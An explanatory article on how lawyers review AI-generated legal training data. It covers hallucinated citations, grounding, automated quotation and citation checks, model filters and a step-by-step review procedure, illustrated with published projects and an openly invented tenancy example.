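# Lawyer review of AI-generated legal training data: how it is done, what it costs and what it misses

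## What lawyers are asked to check, and why

Lawyer review of AI-generated legal training data is a step in making specialised legal language models. A developer has a general language model, such as ChatGPT, write legal questions with answers, or whole conversations between a client and a lawyer. This general model is the drafting model, and its output is synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model rather than collected from real people. Lawyers read the drafts and correct or discard them. The developer then trains a second model, usually a smaller one, on what remains. An item is one unit of review, either a question with its answer and cited law or a single dialogue.

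### What a question-and-answer pair does to a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. With question-and-answer pairs, the developer feeds in a question $x$ and looks at how probable the model finds each successive word $y_t$ of the reference answer, given the question and the words before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower this quantity:

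$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A lower $L$ means that the model assigns a higher probability to the reference answer. After training on thousands of pairs, the model tends to answer new questions in the same format and tone as the reference answers, and to move from a statute to a conclusion in the same way.

The formula does not measure whether the answer is right. If the reference answer cites a repealed statute, training pushes the model towards citing that statute, just as it would for one still in force. Somebody who knows the law has to catch the mistake before the model is trained on it.

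Developers let models write the answers mostly because good ones are scarce. In their survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence*, Hou, Ye and colleagues (2025) attribute the reliance on synthetic data to a lack of high-quality examples, and note that courts are cautious about releasing documents. For *Lawyer LLaMA*, an early Chinese project, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2023) wanted explanations for questions from China's national judicial examination. They found 850 written by experts and generated 42,000 with ChatGPT. They also confined most of their work to marriage law because of the cost of annotation and manual evaluation. Having a lawyer correct a draft looks much cheaper than having one write from scratch.

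### What goes wrong in a legal draft

When Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to act as a lawyer and answer questions about marriage, its drafts tended to cite articles of law that were out of date or did not exist. Fluent output that is false or unsupported is called hallucination. On the examination questions, about a quarter of ChatGPT's explanations ended in the wrong conclusion. The team then gave it the correct answer and asked only for the reasoning, which was still often illogical or hallucinated. Reviewers therefore need to check the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

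An invented article of law is the crudest error, and others are harder to spot. Article 1047 of China's Civil Code allows men to marry at 22 and women at 20. Huang and colleagues quote a model's response that gives both ages correctly but cites Article 32 of the "Marriage and Family Administration Regulations" instead. In another of their examples, a general Chinese model was given the relevant article but applied a restriction on bringing proceedings to the wife, when the article places it on the husband.

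Law also differs by place. In *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, Brandan Davies (2026), a practising lawyer, gives the example of a chatbot that cites a promising Tennessee ruling to somebody facing a charge in Kansas. The person's lawyer must then read the Tennessee decision, find out whether its rule holds in Kansas, and compare the facts of the two cases. Even if the ruling is real and the summary is accurate, the answer can be useless. A model trained on many such items would learn to treat the law of one state as the law of another.

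The usual defence is grounding, which means tying an answer to a supplied legal text. This also gives the reviewer a text to check the answer against. Huang and colleagues built a search component that found the three most relevant articles for each question and put them in ChatGPT's prompt. They measured the benefit on their own trained model, using a small set of 37 real questions about marriage. Among responses that cited articles, 64.8% included a nonexistent one when the model had no retrieved articles, against 25.9% when it did. Wrong titles or article numbers fell from 60.2% to 14.8%. (Their table labels these rows with the names of two differently trained models, so the comparison relies on the description in their prose.) On average, the search component's top three results contained only about 81% of the articles that legal professionals had marked as necessary.

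These figures are from 2023, and nobody should apply them to a current drafting model. *Invitation to cheat* (Scottish Legal News, June 2026) reported a Stanford University study, led by the law professor Julian Nyarko, in which law professors overwhelmingly preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors and flagged them as potentially misleading or harmful far less often. AI answers that are better on average can still be wrong in places, and the old kinds of error still occur. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions involving AI-fabricated material, most of them in cases where people represented themselves. This count shows that invented law still reaches courts, but it is not an error rate and gives little indication of how often a good model, with the statute in its prompt, gets an item wrong.

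### DeliLaw, a worked example

*DeliLaw* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese legal counselling system that had more than 20,000 professional users at the time. The paper describes the training data only briefly. ChatGPT generated questions, answers and multi-turn dialogues based on real laws, and professional lawyers reviewed and modified the drafts. The team then fine-tuned ChatGLM2-6B, an openly available model with about six billion parameters, on the revised drafts and public general-purpose data.

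The detailed account of the dataset is more of a patchwork:

| Component | Source of the answers | Lawyers' part | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from legal websites | Website answers, which GPT-3.5 expanded using the statutes they cited | None described | 28,000 questions selected for rewriting into more complex ones |
| Real-world scenarios in seven areas of law | Not spelled out | Legal experts annotated the items | 3,492 |
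| Criminal and administrative questions | GPT-4, from five retrieved statutes per question | Experts vetted and improved the answers | 602 criminal, 200 administrative |
| Typical civil litigation issues | Legal experts | Experts wrote the answers | 263 |
| Client and lawyer dialogues | GPT-4, from roles the team devised | None described | Not given |

Only in the third row does a model clearly write a draft that a lawyer then corrects. For each of those 802 questions, the team pulled the five most relevant statutes from a legal database, had GPT-4 answer from them, and passed the answer to legal professionals. On the civil issues, the experts did the writing themselves, using a judicial syllogism with the statute as major premise, the facts as minor premise and the judgment as conclusion. The rows with a described role for experts total 4,557 items, so the 802 questions make up less than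 a fifth of the expert work. The website material, which started from a far larger pool, went through automatic cleaning and a language model, with no lawyer review.

DeliLaw states in its overview that lawyers review the dialogues, but its section on how the dialogues were made describes only GPT-4 generating conversations in which a lawyer draws out the facts from a terse client. Lawyers may have read every conversation and the paper left this out, or the overview may overstate the review; the published account doesn't settle which. The claim that lawyers reviewed the data has to hold for each component, and in DeliLaw it clearly holds for only some of them.

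Xie and colleagues also leave out most of what another developer would want to know about the review. They do not report the number of reviewers or the share of drafts the lawyers changed. That share would have been the simplest evidence that the review had an effect. They also did not train a second model on the unreviewed drafts for comparison.

The team tested the finished system by having people score answers from DeliLaw and four other models to 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 3. A 3 required relevant law, a relevant statute and correct logic. A 2 allowed an error about the law if the statute citation and the logic were right. The team concluded that DeliLaw's answers were preferable overall, but against TongYiFaRui, one of the four, DeliLaw had the better response on 30 questions and tied or lost on the other 70. Even a clearer win would be little evidence about the lawyers' review,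 because the test compared whole systems, and DeliLaw combines a base model, a live statute database, general training data and several kinds of legal data.

### How common the practice is

Synthetic data is the norm for legal language models. In the 16 series of models that Hou and colleagues examined, general models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 generated most of the question-and-answer data from exams, case documents, consultation websites and older datasets. Hou and colleagues also report that the field has no widely adopted measure of the quality of such data. Their table of data sources gives no source for 5 of its 15 models.

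The same table shows that developers reuse each other's datasets. Two of the models, Fuzi-Mingcha and LexiLaw, drew on the Lawyer LLaMA data, which Huang and colleagues had warned "has not been rigorously vetted and may contain erroneous content". A drafting error that nobody caught in one project can therefore turn up in the next, where the developers may never have seen the original prompt. Hou and colleagues did not count how many of the 16 series had lawyers check the drafts, so much less is known about how common review is than about how common model-written legal data is.

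The roles have shifted in later research. In *LegalMidm* (2026), on a Korean legal model, the people who built the data had to prove their legal qualifications. *From Query to Counsel* (2026) uses a language model to write deliberately inferior answers to questions from real people seeking legal advice in Chinese. Each inferior answer is paired with a good one, so that training can teach the new model to prefer the good answer. A reviewer would need to confirm that the bad answer really is worse.

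Companies now often talk about the lawyers who help train their models. Thomson Reuters (2025), which owns the legal database Westlaw, announced a model that would learn "directly from thousands of subject-matter experts". When the model, Thomson, arrived in August 2026, the company gave a more specific account, reported in LawNext's *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson its own proprietary LLM trained on Westlaw* (2026). It said hundreds of experts had helped choose what to train for, written many thousands of example answers, and judged outputs blind against rival models. In *How we built Thomson*, Kardos-Nyheim (2026) concedes that "trained with expert input" means little until a developer explains how a lawyer's judgement becomes a training signal. His explanation is mostly about lawyers setting standards. They wrote lists of what a correct response must contain and spent thousands of hours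 choosing between model outputs.

That is quite different from correcting drafts one by one. Chen, Parker and colleagues say in *Thomson*, the technical report, that they skipped a separate round of supervised fine-tuning because it tends to make a model forget other skills, and relied instead on preference pairs and reinforcement learning (training by scored attempts). The model's training still included synthetic data. According to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, synthetic examples of professional tasks made up about a third of a 200-billion-token training set. That third is roughly 50 billion words, since a token is a word or part of one. At 250 words a minute, the company's 1,500 or so attorney-editors would each need more than a working year to read it once. Lawyers can shape or sample data at that scale, but they cannot review every item.

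The closest commercial match to DeliLaw comes from Harvey, a legal AI company. *Training Frontier Review Table Models With Applied Compute* describes a Harvey model that answers questions about large sets of documents. General models simulated users and wrote the questions, AI agents with access to the documents determined the reference answers, and "human experts" compared answers across agents in several rounds of quality control. The new model's attempts were then scored against the reference answers, so a wrong reference answer would reward wrong attempts. Harvey does not say whether the experts were lawyers or how often they overruled the agents. For another model, Tenet, Harvey reports using a mix of synthetic data, public legal data and human expert data.

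Mercor, a recruiting company, places tens of thousands of professionals, including lawyers, in part-time contracts to create training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). In an advert headed *Attorney*, Mercor seeks lawyers to "review and refine AI-generated legal outputs for accuracy and clarity". The role also includes writing prompts and assessing model responses, so one contract can cover several jobs that should be distinguished.

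### Training data, test data and advice to a client

Many of the best-documented reviews concern test data, the questions with known answers that developers use to measure a model. For example, in *CrossLex* (2026), a test of legal reasoning across jurisdictions, two legally trained reviewers independently examined each item that had passed an automatic check. They asked whether the answer followed from the law, whether the cited authority supported it, whether the wrong options were plausible but distinguishable, and whether every rule belonged to the right legal system. They could accept, revise or reject each item, and 6,149 items remained.

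Reviewing training data would involve much the same work as reviewing a test set, but mistakes have different consequences. A wrong answer in a test set lowers the score of every model that gets the question right but leaves the models unchanged, whereas a wrong answer in a training set changes what a model tells people. Doubtful questions can also be treated differently. *CrossLex* reviewers could exclude ambiguous or borderline items, which is sensible when each question needs a firm answer key. Kardos-Nyheim argues that when careful experts continue to disagree, the question is usually contested, and that a model should learn that it is. A model would have little chance to learn this from a training set without any contested questions.

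Checking an AI answer for a client is a different job again, even though the lawyer may look up the same statute. Davies imagines a business owner who asks a chatbot whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. The chatbot may point to the right clause, but her lawyer would also want to know how she replied to the supplier on hearing that the goods would be late, since an email agreeing to a new date could matter more than the clause. The lawyer can ask her, whereas a reviewer of training data must notice from the item alone that the question leaves out a fact the answer depends on. The fix is to add the fact to the question or rewrite the answer to say what would change if such an email existed.

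## Drafting questions and answers so that they can be checked

How much work a lawyer has to do on an item depends largely on how the developer prepared it. If the developer supplies the provision the item relies on, with its exact wording, the lawyer can start by reading instead of first doing the legal research that a bare question and answer would require.

### The source text

Statutes are the easiest source to check against, because they come in numbered units with an official wording. In *Leveraging LLMs to Build a Semi-Synthetic Dataset for Legal Information Retrieval*, Proietti, Passaro and Lenci (2025) chose the Italian Civil Code for its short, self-contained articles. Removing repealed and badly extracted articles left 2,927. Longer statutes need more preparation. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 1,915 items on Canadian federal law. They removed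 repealed acts and anything under 255 characters, then split the longest acts at their Part headings to fit the drafting model's input. A Part may depend on a definition in another Part that the model never sees, so the team let the model reject an excerpt for any of five reasons, including heavy reliance on material outside it.

A judgment supplies real facts and a known outcome. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, took both question and answer from Chinese court documents and had a model write only the reasoning between them. Judgments also recount arguments the court rejected, and a drafting model can mistake one of these for the holding. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report*, kept only the passages with the court's findings, reasoning and result. They also left out most procedural rulings and used nothing from before 2020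 in their main dataset.

Real client questions are the closest to what users will ask the trained model, but they are the hardest to check because they come without the relevant legal provisions. Someone has to find those provisions, and a search component can miss some, as Huang and colleagues found with theirs.

The source also has to suit the kind of question. An article that defines an offence can support a question about which rule applies, but not one about the sentence in a particular case. *Legal-R1* (2026), a paper on a Chinese legal model, checks for this before drafting. A coarse filter compares the type of source with the task, and a model then decides whether the text contains the facts and conditions that the task needs. If it doesn't, the task is skipped, which costs less than generating a fluent answer that the source can't support and then having to catch it.

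### Answering from memory or from supplied law

A drafting model can answer from what it learned in training or from law that the developer puts in the prompt. *SELF-EXPERTISE* (Kim, Jung and Koo, 2024) compared the two approaches for Korean law, starting from 980 items written by legal experts. In the paper's own method, GPT-3.5 extracted the legal knowledge from each expert answer. GPT-4 then wrote new questions from that knowledge and answered each in eight styles, with the knowledge in its prompt. This produced 19,184 items. For comparison, GPT-4 generated about as many items from the same 980 using an older method, Self-Instruct, in which it relied on the law it had learned in training.

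They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on each set, and two lawyers scored the responses for accuracy from 1 to 5. The model trained on grounded drafts scored 3.88 on questions about law covered by the original 980 items and 2.98 on questions about other law. The model trained on drafts from memory scored 1.25 on both. The two datasets also differed in style, so supplied law may not explain all of this very large gap. A third model, trained only on the 980 expert items, scored 2.88 on other law, so the 19,184 grounded drafts derived from those items were hardly more useful there than the items themselves.

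Those scores are for trained models, but the lawyers also checked the data directly, using a random sample of 100 grounded items. They judged 88% of the outputs correct and acceptable, but found correct terms and knowledge in only 77% of them. The 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote these answers, and a current model would probably do better. Still, supplying the law doesn't guarantee that the model will interpret it correctly.

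### The prompt and the fields

In the LexPro report, Chen and colleagues print a very simple drafting prompt. The model receives a piece of legal text and a number, and returns that many question-and-answer pairs. The sample question is "What is Article 96 of the Civil Code?" A reviewer can check the answer in seconds, but the item teaches a model to recite provisions, and few people with a legal problem ask anything like it. The output has no fields for the provision, jurisdiction or date, so a reviewer who sees an item without its source text has to work out all three.

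Xu and colleagues require much more. One model writes a scenario and a question, lists every claim the item relies on, and quotes the words of the act that support each claim. A section number alone does not count as evidence. A second model, from a different developer, then answers with the act in its prompt. It first labels the materials sufficient or insufficient and names anything missing, then gives its reasoning, a short answer and its quotations in separate fields. The requested number of questions is a maximum, so the first model does not have to write near-duplicates when an act has little material.

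The sufficiency label addresses questions that omit a fact the answer depends on, a problem described in the previous section. In 334 items, the first model deliberately left out such a fact without hinting at the gap. An example in the prompt reads "Determine whether the Minister's direction is valid and enforceable against Arthur." The second model is not told which items these are, so a program can flag any of them labelled "sufficient".

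Xu and colleagues' prompts include the name of the act and its jurisdiction but no date, so nobody can tell whether a later amendment affects the item. The table below shows a fuller record for an invented item from a fictional state.

| Field | Invented item | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | State of Arden | It matches the jurisdiction of the source text |
| Law and date | Residential Tenancies Act, as in force on 1 March 2026 | The database holds this version |
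| Provision | Section 12(1) | The section exists in this version |
| Quotation | "A landlord may deduct repair costs from a deposit only if the landlord sends the tenant an itemised list within 14 days after the tenancy ends." | These words occur in section 12(1) |
| Question | My lease ran until 31 March 2026, but I moved out on 10 March. My landlord sent me an itemised list of repairs on 9 April. Can he take the cost out of my deposit? | It does not contain the answer or duplicate another item |
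| Answer | No. Under section 12(1) the landlord had 14 days to send the list. You left on 10 March, so the deadline was 24 March and he missed it. | It has the required format and cites the provision in the record |

### What a text match can establish

*LegalMidm*, the Korean project, used the simplest kind of text check. The team gave GPT-4o full Korean statutes and had it write questions, answers and references. A program then checked whether each reference appeared character for character in the source, and the team discarded any question-answer pair that failed. The check costs almost nothing and catches invented wording if the reference is a quotation.

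It is less clear whether the references were quotations. The team's drafting prompt instructed GPT-4o to put only the title of the law and the article numbers in the reference field, but also to give the quoted legal text in full. If the field held only a label such as "Article 7", a match would show only that the statute contains that label, as almost any statute with at least seven articles does. The team doesn't report how many pairs it discarded, so its claim that the check grounds each pair in the law is hard to assess.

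A strict substring test also rejects good quotations. Xu and colleagues noticed that their answering model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied, and skipped the subparagraphs in between. Lawyers quote selectively in the same way, but a plain substring test would treat the result as a fabrication. The team therefore sorts quotations into six tiers:

- **exact:** the quotation is identical to a passage in the act
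- **normalised:** it is identical once a program evens out spacing and text formatting
- **cleaned:** it is identical once the program also strips quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation
- **assembled:** it consists of separate fragments, all of which occur word for word in the act
- **partial:** at least half of the fragments occur in the act
- **unsupported:** none of the above holds

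Items with a quotation in the last two tiers are excluded. The "assembled" tier needs some care because every fragment can be real while the skipped words contain the exception that decides the case. A program cannot determine whether a gap is harmless, but it can mark the gap so that a reviewer reads the missing words.

The invented item about the deposit has no gaps, but its answer is wrong. The quotation is exact, the section exists and the version is right. However, the 14 days run from the end of the tenancy, and the answer counts them from the day the tenant moved out. If the tenancy ended with the lease on 31 March, the deadline was 14 April and the landlord's list was five days early. A lawyer would also ask whether moving out early had ended the tenancy, which depends on other sections and perhaps on what the landlord and tenant agreed. If the act also had a subsection (3) that lifted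 the deadline for tenants who leave no forwarding address, the quotation from subsection (1) would still match, but the question would need to say whether the tenant had left one.

Text matching can also find words that should not be there. *Legal-R1* discards a question if the answer appears in it word for word, or if it contains a criminal sentence, fine or similar value in the form expected of the answer. This rule could remove fair questions, such as whether a three-year sentence is normal. *Legal-R1* also checks every source text for runs of text shared with the test sets it plans to use, and drops sources that overlap too much. It does this before drafting because a model may paraphrase the source, which would make the overlap hard to find in the finished question.

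### Looking citations up

A substring test needs a source text to compare with. When the model cites law that nobody supplied, a program has to look up the law's name and article number in a database and compare the wording. The same check can also serve during training. Hu and colleagues reward a model partly for citing authentic statutes, which shapes its answers but does not remove bad items from the data.

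*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, scores separately whether a cited source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the claim. Looking up the source settles whether it exists and can help check the description. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from American appellate briefs and gave language models search tools to find them. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the non-existent cases. GPT-5, which found the most errors overall, caught 83.2% of the misstated holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. It also raised many false alarms, as only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error.

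A failed lookup is weak evidence that a case is invented. In the same test, CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, returned nothing for 132 genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A program should record a citation it can't find as unresolved. Replacing the draft would cost the developer little, but doing so each time would skew the dataset towards well-known cases.

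More retrieval does not remove the problem either, because a system with more law to cite has more opportunities to cite it badly. Li and colleagues gave one system a search tool for statutes and then added one for cases. Across 72 reports, the number of case citations rose from 4 with no tools to 146 with both. The average citation reliability score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 with statute search alone to 0.74 with both.

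### Where to put the reference in training

When each item has a separate field for its reference, the developer can choose how to use the reference in training. *LegalMidm* compared three formats on the same synthetic items. In the first, the model learned to produce the answer from the question alone. In the second, it learned to produce the answer followed by the reference. In the third, it was given both the question and the reference and learned to produce the answer.

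| Measure | No reference | Reference in the output | Reference in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and summaries, text overlap | 45.83 | 47.53 | 46.89 |
| Complaints and summaries, GPT-4o's score | 8.27 | 8.30 | 8.31 |
| Open questions, text overlap | 14.58 | 16.80 | 17.74 |
| Open questions, GPT-4o's score | 5.99 | 5.70 | 6.10 |
| Multiple choice, accuracy | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Text overlap here means ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in the response in the same order. GPT-4o scored the responses out of 10. The team put the reference in the input for its final model, and the results mildly support this choice, since that format was best on four of the five measures, but mostly by small margins. Each task had only 100 test questions, so the difference between 0.64 and 0.65 is one multiple-choice question, and the drop from 0.64 to 0.56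 is eight. None of the five measures is a lawyer's judgement of whether the answers are correct.

A developer who trains a model with the law in the input should expect to supply the law when people use the model too. Xu and colleagues trained a small, four-billion-parameter model this way and tested it with and without the statute. With the statute, 19.5% of its quotations had no traceable source in the act. Without it, the share rose to 83.2%, though the model still wrote in the same fluent legal style. The untrained version did even worse without the statute (96.7%), but many of its responses were visibly broken, so readers could at least see that something was wrong.

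### A model as the first filter

After the mechanical checks, many developers have a language model judge the drafts before any person does. Proietti and colleagues measured how well this works for a narrow task. They paired questions with articles of the Italian Civil Code to train search systems, so their items contain no answers. For each article, GPT-4o wrote as many questions as the article had sentences, up to eight, which gave 8,076 questions in total. The same model then decided whether the article contained the answer to each question, and accepted 66% of them.

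Human annotators then judged a random 1,200 of the questions and accepted 86%. They had at least a master's degree, though the paper doesn't describe them as lawyers. Only one person judged each set of 100 questions, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. On the same 1,200 questions, GPT-4o again accepted 66%, but it accepted 82% when the team added one good and one bad example to the prompt. Proietti and colleagues conclude that two examples bring the model close to human judgement.

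For a filter, the number of bad questions that get through matters more. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's totals and its rounded recall figures.

| | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good questions wrongly rejected, of 1,036 | 290 | 117 |
| Bad questions wrongly accepted, of 164 | 46 | 63 |

The two examples made the model agree with people more often, and they also made it a leakier filter. Its catch rate, the share of bad questions it noticed, fell from about 72% to about 62%. Which version is better depends on what the developer is short of. Writing and judging all the questions cost less than 30 dollars, so rejecting 290 good ones is no great loss, whereas each bad one that gets through takes up a reviewer's time or ends up in the training data. For this purpose the version that looked worse in the comparison is probably the better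 one. (A strict filter might also reject the more unusual questions first, so somebody should read a sample of the rejects.)

Checking whether an article contains an answer is much easier than checking whether an answer is right. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested the harder skill by replacing either the case or only the page number in real citations from American court opinions and briefs, then asking models whether the cited text supported the claim. The models caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page on the right topic even if it did not support the point. Telling them to verify support on the cited page helped, but also caused more false alarms. Newer models may do better, but newer or larger models were not reliably stronger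 in this test, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than the older Claude Sonnet 4. Verma did not test statutes, where the equivalent mistake would be citing the wrong subsection of the right section. A filter that relies on topic could easily miss that mistake.

Model filters are nonetheless common. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, kept 23,905 of 31,777 German drafts after a model had compared each with its statute. Xu and colleagues took more care than most over the judge's instructions. Their judge came from a third developer, had to work through the statute before reading the answer's conclusion, and had to name a specific defect whenever it gave less than full marks. But the team ran it on only a sample, removed the bad items it found and kept all the unchecked ones, so the published dataset presumably contains defects of the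 same kinds. A Canadian legal expert was also supposed to review some of the items but did not finish in time.

### Which checks to finish first

Software should first run every check that has a definite answer and needs no legal interpretation. Before drafting, it should confirm that the source is in force, comes from the right jurisdiction and does not overlap with the test sets. After drafting, it should check the format, confirm that the cited provision exists and is quoted accurately, and look for duplicates and leaked answers. An item that fails one of these checks can usually be discarded without a lawyer seeing it. The exceptions are items with citations that a database cannot resolve or quotations with gaps, because a failure or warning may only reflect the limits of the check.

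The next step is a model filter set to reject too many questions and answers rather than too few. It is most useful for catching questions that the source cannot answer. Its approval shouldn't count as a legal check, because the errors it misses are often answers that address the right topic but misstate the law.

The lawyer then has to decide whether the cited provision governs the problem, whether an exception or a definition elsewhere changes the result, and whether the answer applies the rule correctly to the facts. The quotation is of little help with the first two questions, because the drafting model selected it to support its own answer. The reviewer's screen should therefore show the whole section and give easy access to the definitions and neighbouring provisions. In the deposit example, a lawyer could catch the miscounted deadline from the quotation alone, but would need the rest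 of the act to learn that a missing forwarding address changes the answer.

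## Reviewing one question and answer, step by step

Legal datasets have no standard review procedure, but a careful lawyer would handle an item in roughly this order:

1. Read the question without the answer and note any missing fact that could change the result.
2. Open every authority the answer cites, and confirm that it exists and was in force on the relevant date.
3. Decide whether each authority supports the conclusion that the answer draws from it.
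4. Look for exceptions, definitions and contrary authority that the answer leaves out.
5. Check how the answer applies the rule to the facts.
6. Accept, revise or reject the item, and record the reason.

The reviewer reads the question before the answer, because a fluent answer can bias them towards its conclusion. In the deposit example from the previous section, a lawyer who writes down "when did the tenancy end?" before reading the answer is more likely to notice that it counts the 14 days from the wrong date.

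### What published projects told their reviewers

Three projects published criteria detailed enough to compare with these steps. All three were building tests, although *CrossLex* also sets aside 70% of its items for training.

*KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a test of Korean statute law in which most questions need two or three provisions. GPT-4o wrote a question that one provision could answer, extended it one provision at a time, and turned each version into a short scenario about people such as "Person A". It then filtered its own drafts with two checks. In the Full Check, it assessed whether the scenario fitted the provisions and whether the answer was correct and followed without unstated assumptions. In the Partial Check, it was given only some of a question's provisions and assessed whether they were enough to answer it. If they were, the team dropped the question, because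 it did not need all the provisions supplied with it.

| Items remaining | One provision | Two | Three | Four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 648 | 677 | 1,353 | 357 | 3,035 |
| Passed the Full Check | 636 | 647 | 1,273 | 337 | 2,893 |
| Passed the Partial Check | 614 | 164 | 58 | 4 | 840 |
| Passed both | 601 | 160 | 51 | 4 | 816 |
| Went to human reviewers | 67 | 158 | 51 | 4 | 280 |
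| Kept | 55 | 125 | 46 | 0 | 226 |

The team excluded 93% of the drafts in this table, most of them because they failed the Partial Check, which measures whether a question is demanding enough for this test. A question that needs only one of its two provisions can still be good training data, so 93% is not the share of drafts that were bad. The team also set aside 536 drafts that had passed both checks, to keep the simplest questions from dominating. Just 142 drafts failed the Full Check, the only filter that tested whether the law was right.

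Human reviewers removed 54 of the remaining 280 items (19%), all of which GPT-4o had judged correct. Some of the removed items may have contained no legal error, since reviewers could also drop an item for clumsy wording or for not needing all its provisions.

Law graduates and students first gave each item one of three labels:

- **Pass:** the item is accurate, coherent and closely tied to the statutes.
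- **Revise:** the item has a defect that the reviewer can repair, such as confused parties, an impossible timeline, a question that names the article it is asking about, or a wrong or vague answer.
- **Hold:** repair is not feasible, for example because the question depends on outside law or an unstated assumption.

The team made some Hold items usable by adding a provision, and excluded those that needed case law. Three other experts then rated each item from 1 to 5 for fluency, practicality, relevance and legal accuracy. A question like "What is the definition of a car?" was supposed to score low on practicality. The experts also gave a yes-or-no judgement on complexity, meaning whether the question needed every provision supplied. The team kept an item only if it averaged at least 3 on each of the four scales and got a yes on complexity from two of the three experts.

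Averaging experts' scores is a poor way to judge legal accuracy. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 average 3, so an item could pass even if one expert rated its law "very poor". This was probably rare, as the published items average 4.5 for accuracy, but a veto would work better for a training set. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a veto in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, when three lawyers checked 100 items from their training data. An item counted as low quality if it failed any of three criteria: correct provisions, helpful advice and practical usefulness.

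*CrossLex* groups its reviewers' questions, described earlier, under five headings: answer correctness, citation sufficiency, distractor quality (how good the wrong options are), jurisdiction consistency and hard-case adjudication. Jurisdiction consistency is a separate heading because the benchmark tests the same facts under three legal systems. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent. *CrossLex* assigned reviewers by jurisdiction and settled disagreements by going back to the official sources. It also revalidated every revised item, which is worth copying because an edit can introduce an error into a part that was correct.

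The test set that Hu, Gan and colleagues built, LegalHalBench, comes with a list of five errors that models make in legal answers:

- **Incorrect law name:** calling the Clean Air Act the "Air Protection Act".
- **Incorrect number:** citing section 302 instead of section 303.
- **Invented provision:** citing an article on data privacy in a law that has no such article.
- **Irrelevant provision:** citing a real rule on road safety in answer to a question about inheritance.
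- **Advice that contradicts the law:** recommending something the law prohibits.

The table below matches the three sets of criteria to the steps.

| Step | KoBLEX | *CrossLex* | LegalHalBench errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Hold, if the question needs unstated assumptions | Hard-case adjudication | None |
| Authority exists | No separate criterion, as the team supplied the provisions | Citation sufficiency | Incorrect name, incorrect number, invented provision |
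| Authority supports the conclusion | Relevance, legal accuracy | Citation sufficiency, jurisdiction consistency | Irrelevant provision |
| Exceptions and contrary authority | Only within the supplied provisions | Answer correctness, by implication | None |
| Application to the facts | Legal accuracy | Answer correctness | Advice that contradicts the law |

The row on exceptions is the weakest. Lee and colleagues told reviewers to keep to the supplied provisions even where legal practice might differ. That makes sense for testing how well a model reasons from given statutes, but if the answers are used to train a model that will advise people, reviewers following this instruction would approve some that a practising lawyer knows to be incomplete.

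### A forged certificate

One published KoBLEX item shows how much can depend on this. Person B forged an official document certifying qualifications. Person A bought it and, in the English version, "attempted to use it to gain employment". The question asks what penalties they face for forging and using the document. According to the answer, B faces up to ten years in prison under Article 225 of the Criminal Act, and A, "having used" the document, faces up to ten years under Article 229.

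The scenario leaves out facts that could change the answer. It doesn't state that A knew the certificate was forged. Buying it from a private seller suggests that A knew, but under Article 13 a person who is unaware of the facts that make up an offence is generally not punishable. B's position is also unclear, because the English text calls the document "falsely issued", which could mean that an official issued a false certificate at work. That is a different offence, under Article 227, with a maximum of seven years or a fine. A's penalty would change too, because Article 229 gives the user of a document the penalty for the offence that produced it. The scenario also has no date, which matters because Article 1 normally applies the law in force at the time of the act.

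**The cited articles.** Both articles are in KLRI's *Criminal Act* (2017), an English translation from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, and their content matches the item. The translation calls the use of a forged document "uttering", an old legal term for passing it off as genuine. It includes amendments only up to December 2017, so a reviewer would still need to compare the articles with the current Korean text.

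The reviewer checks whether the cited articles support the conclusion. Article 225 supports the answer about B, assuming B was not acting as an official. Article 229 supports the answer about A only if A used the certificate, but the scenario describes an attempt.

Before calling this a legal error, the reviewer should check the original Korean item. Lee and colleagues translated the scenarios, questions and answers with GPT-4o. The question and the answer both refer to using the document, and only the scenario contains the word "attempted". If the Korean sentence meant that A used the certificate to try to get a job, GPT-4o could easily have attached the attempt to the wrong verb. If so, the original is consistent and only the translation needs correcting.

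If the Korean is ambiguous too, the reviewer needs to know when use is complete. LegalEngine, a legal website, has a rough English translation of a Korean Supreme Court decision about forged documents sent by post. The court held that use is complete once the other party is able to see the document, even if they never look at it, so a posted document is used when it arrives. The decision concerned private documents under Article 234, so the reviewer should confirm that the same test applies to official ones. If it does, A used the certificate as soon as an employer received it, whether or not A got the job.

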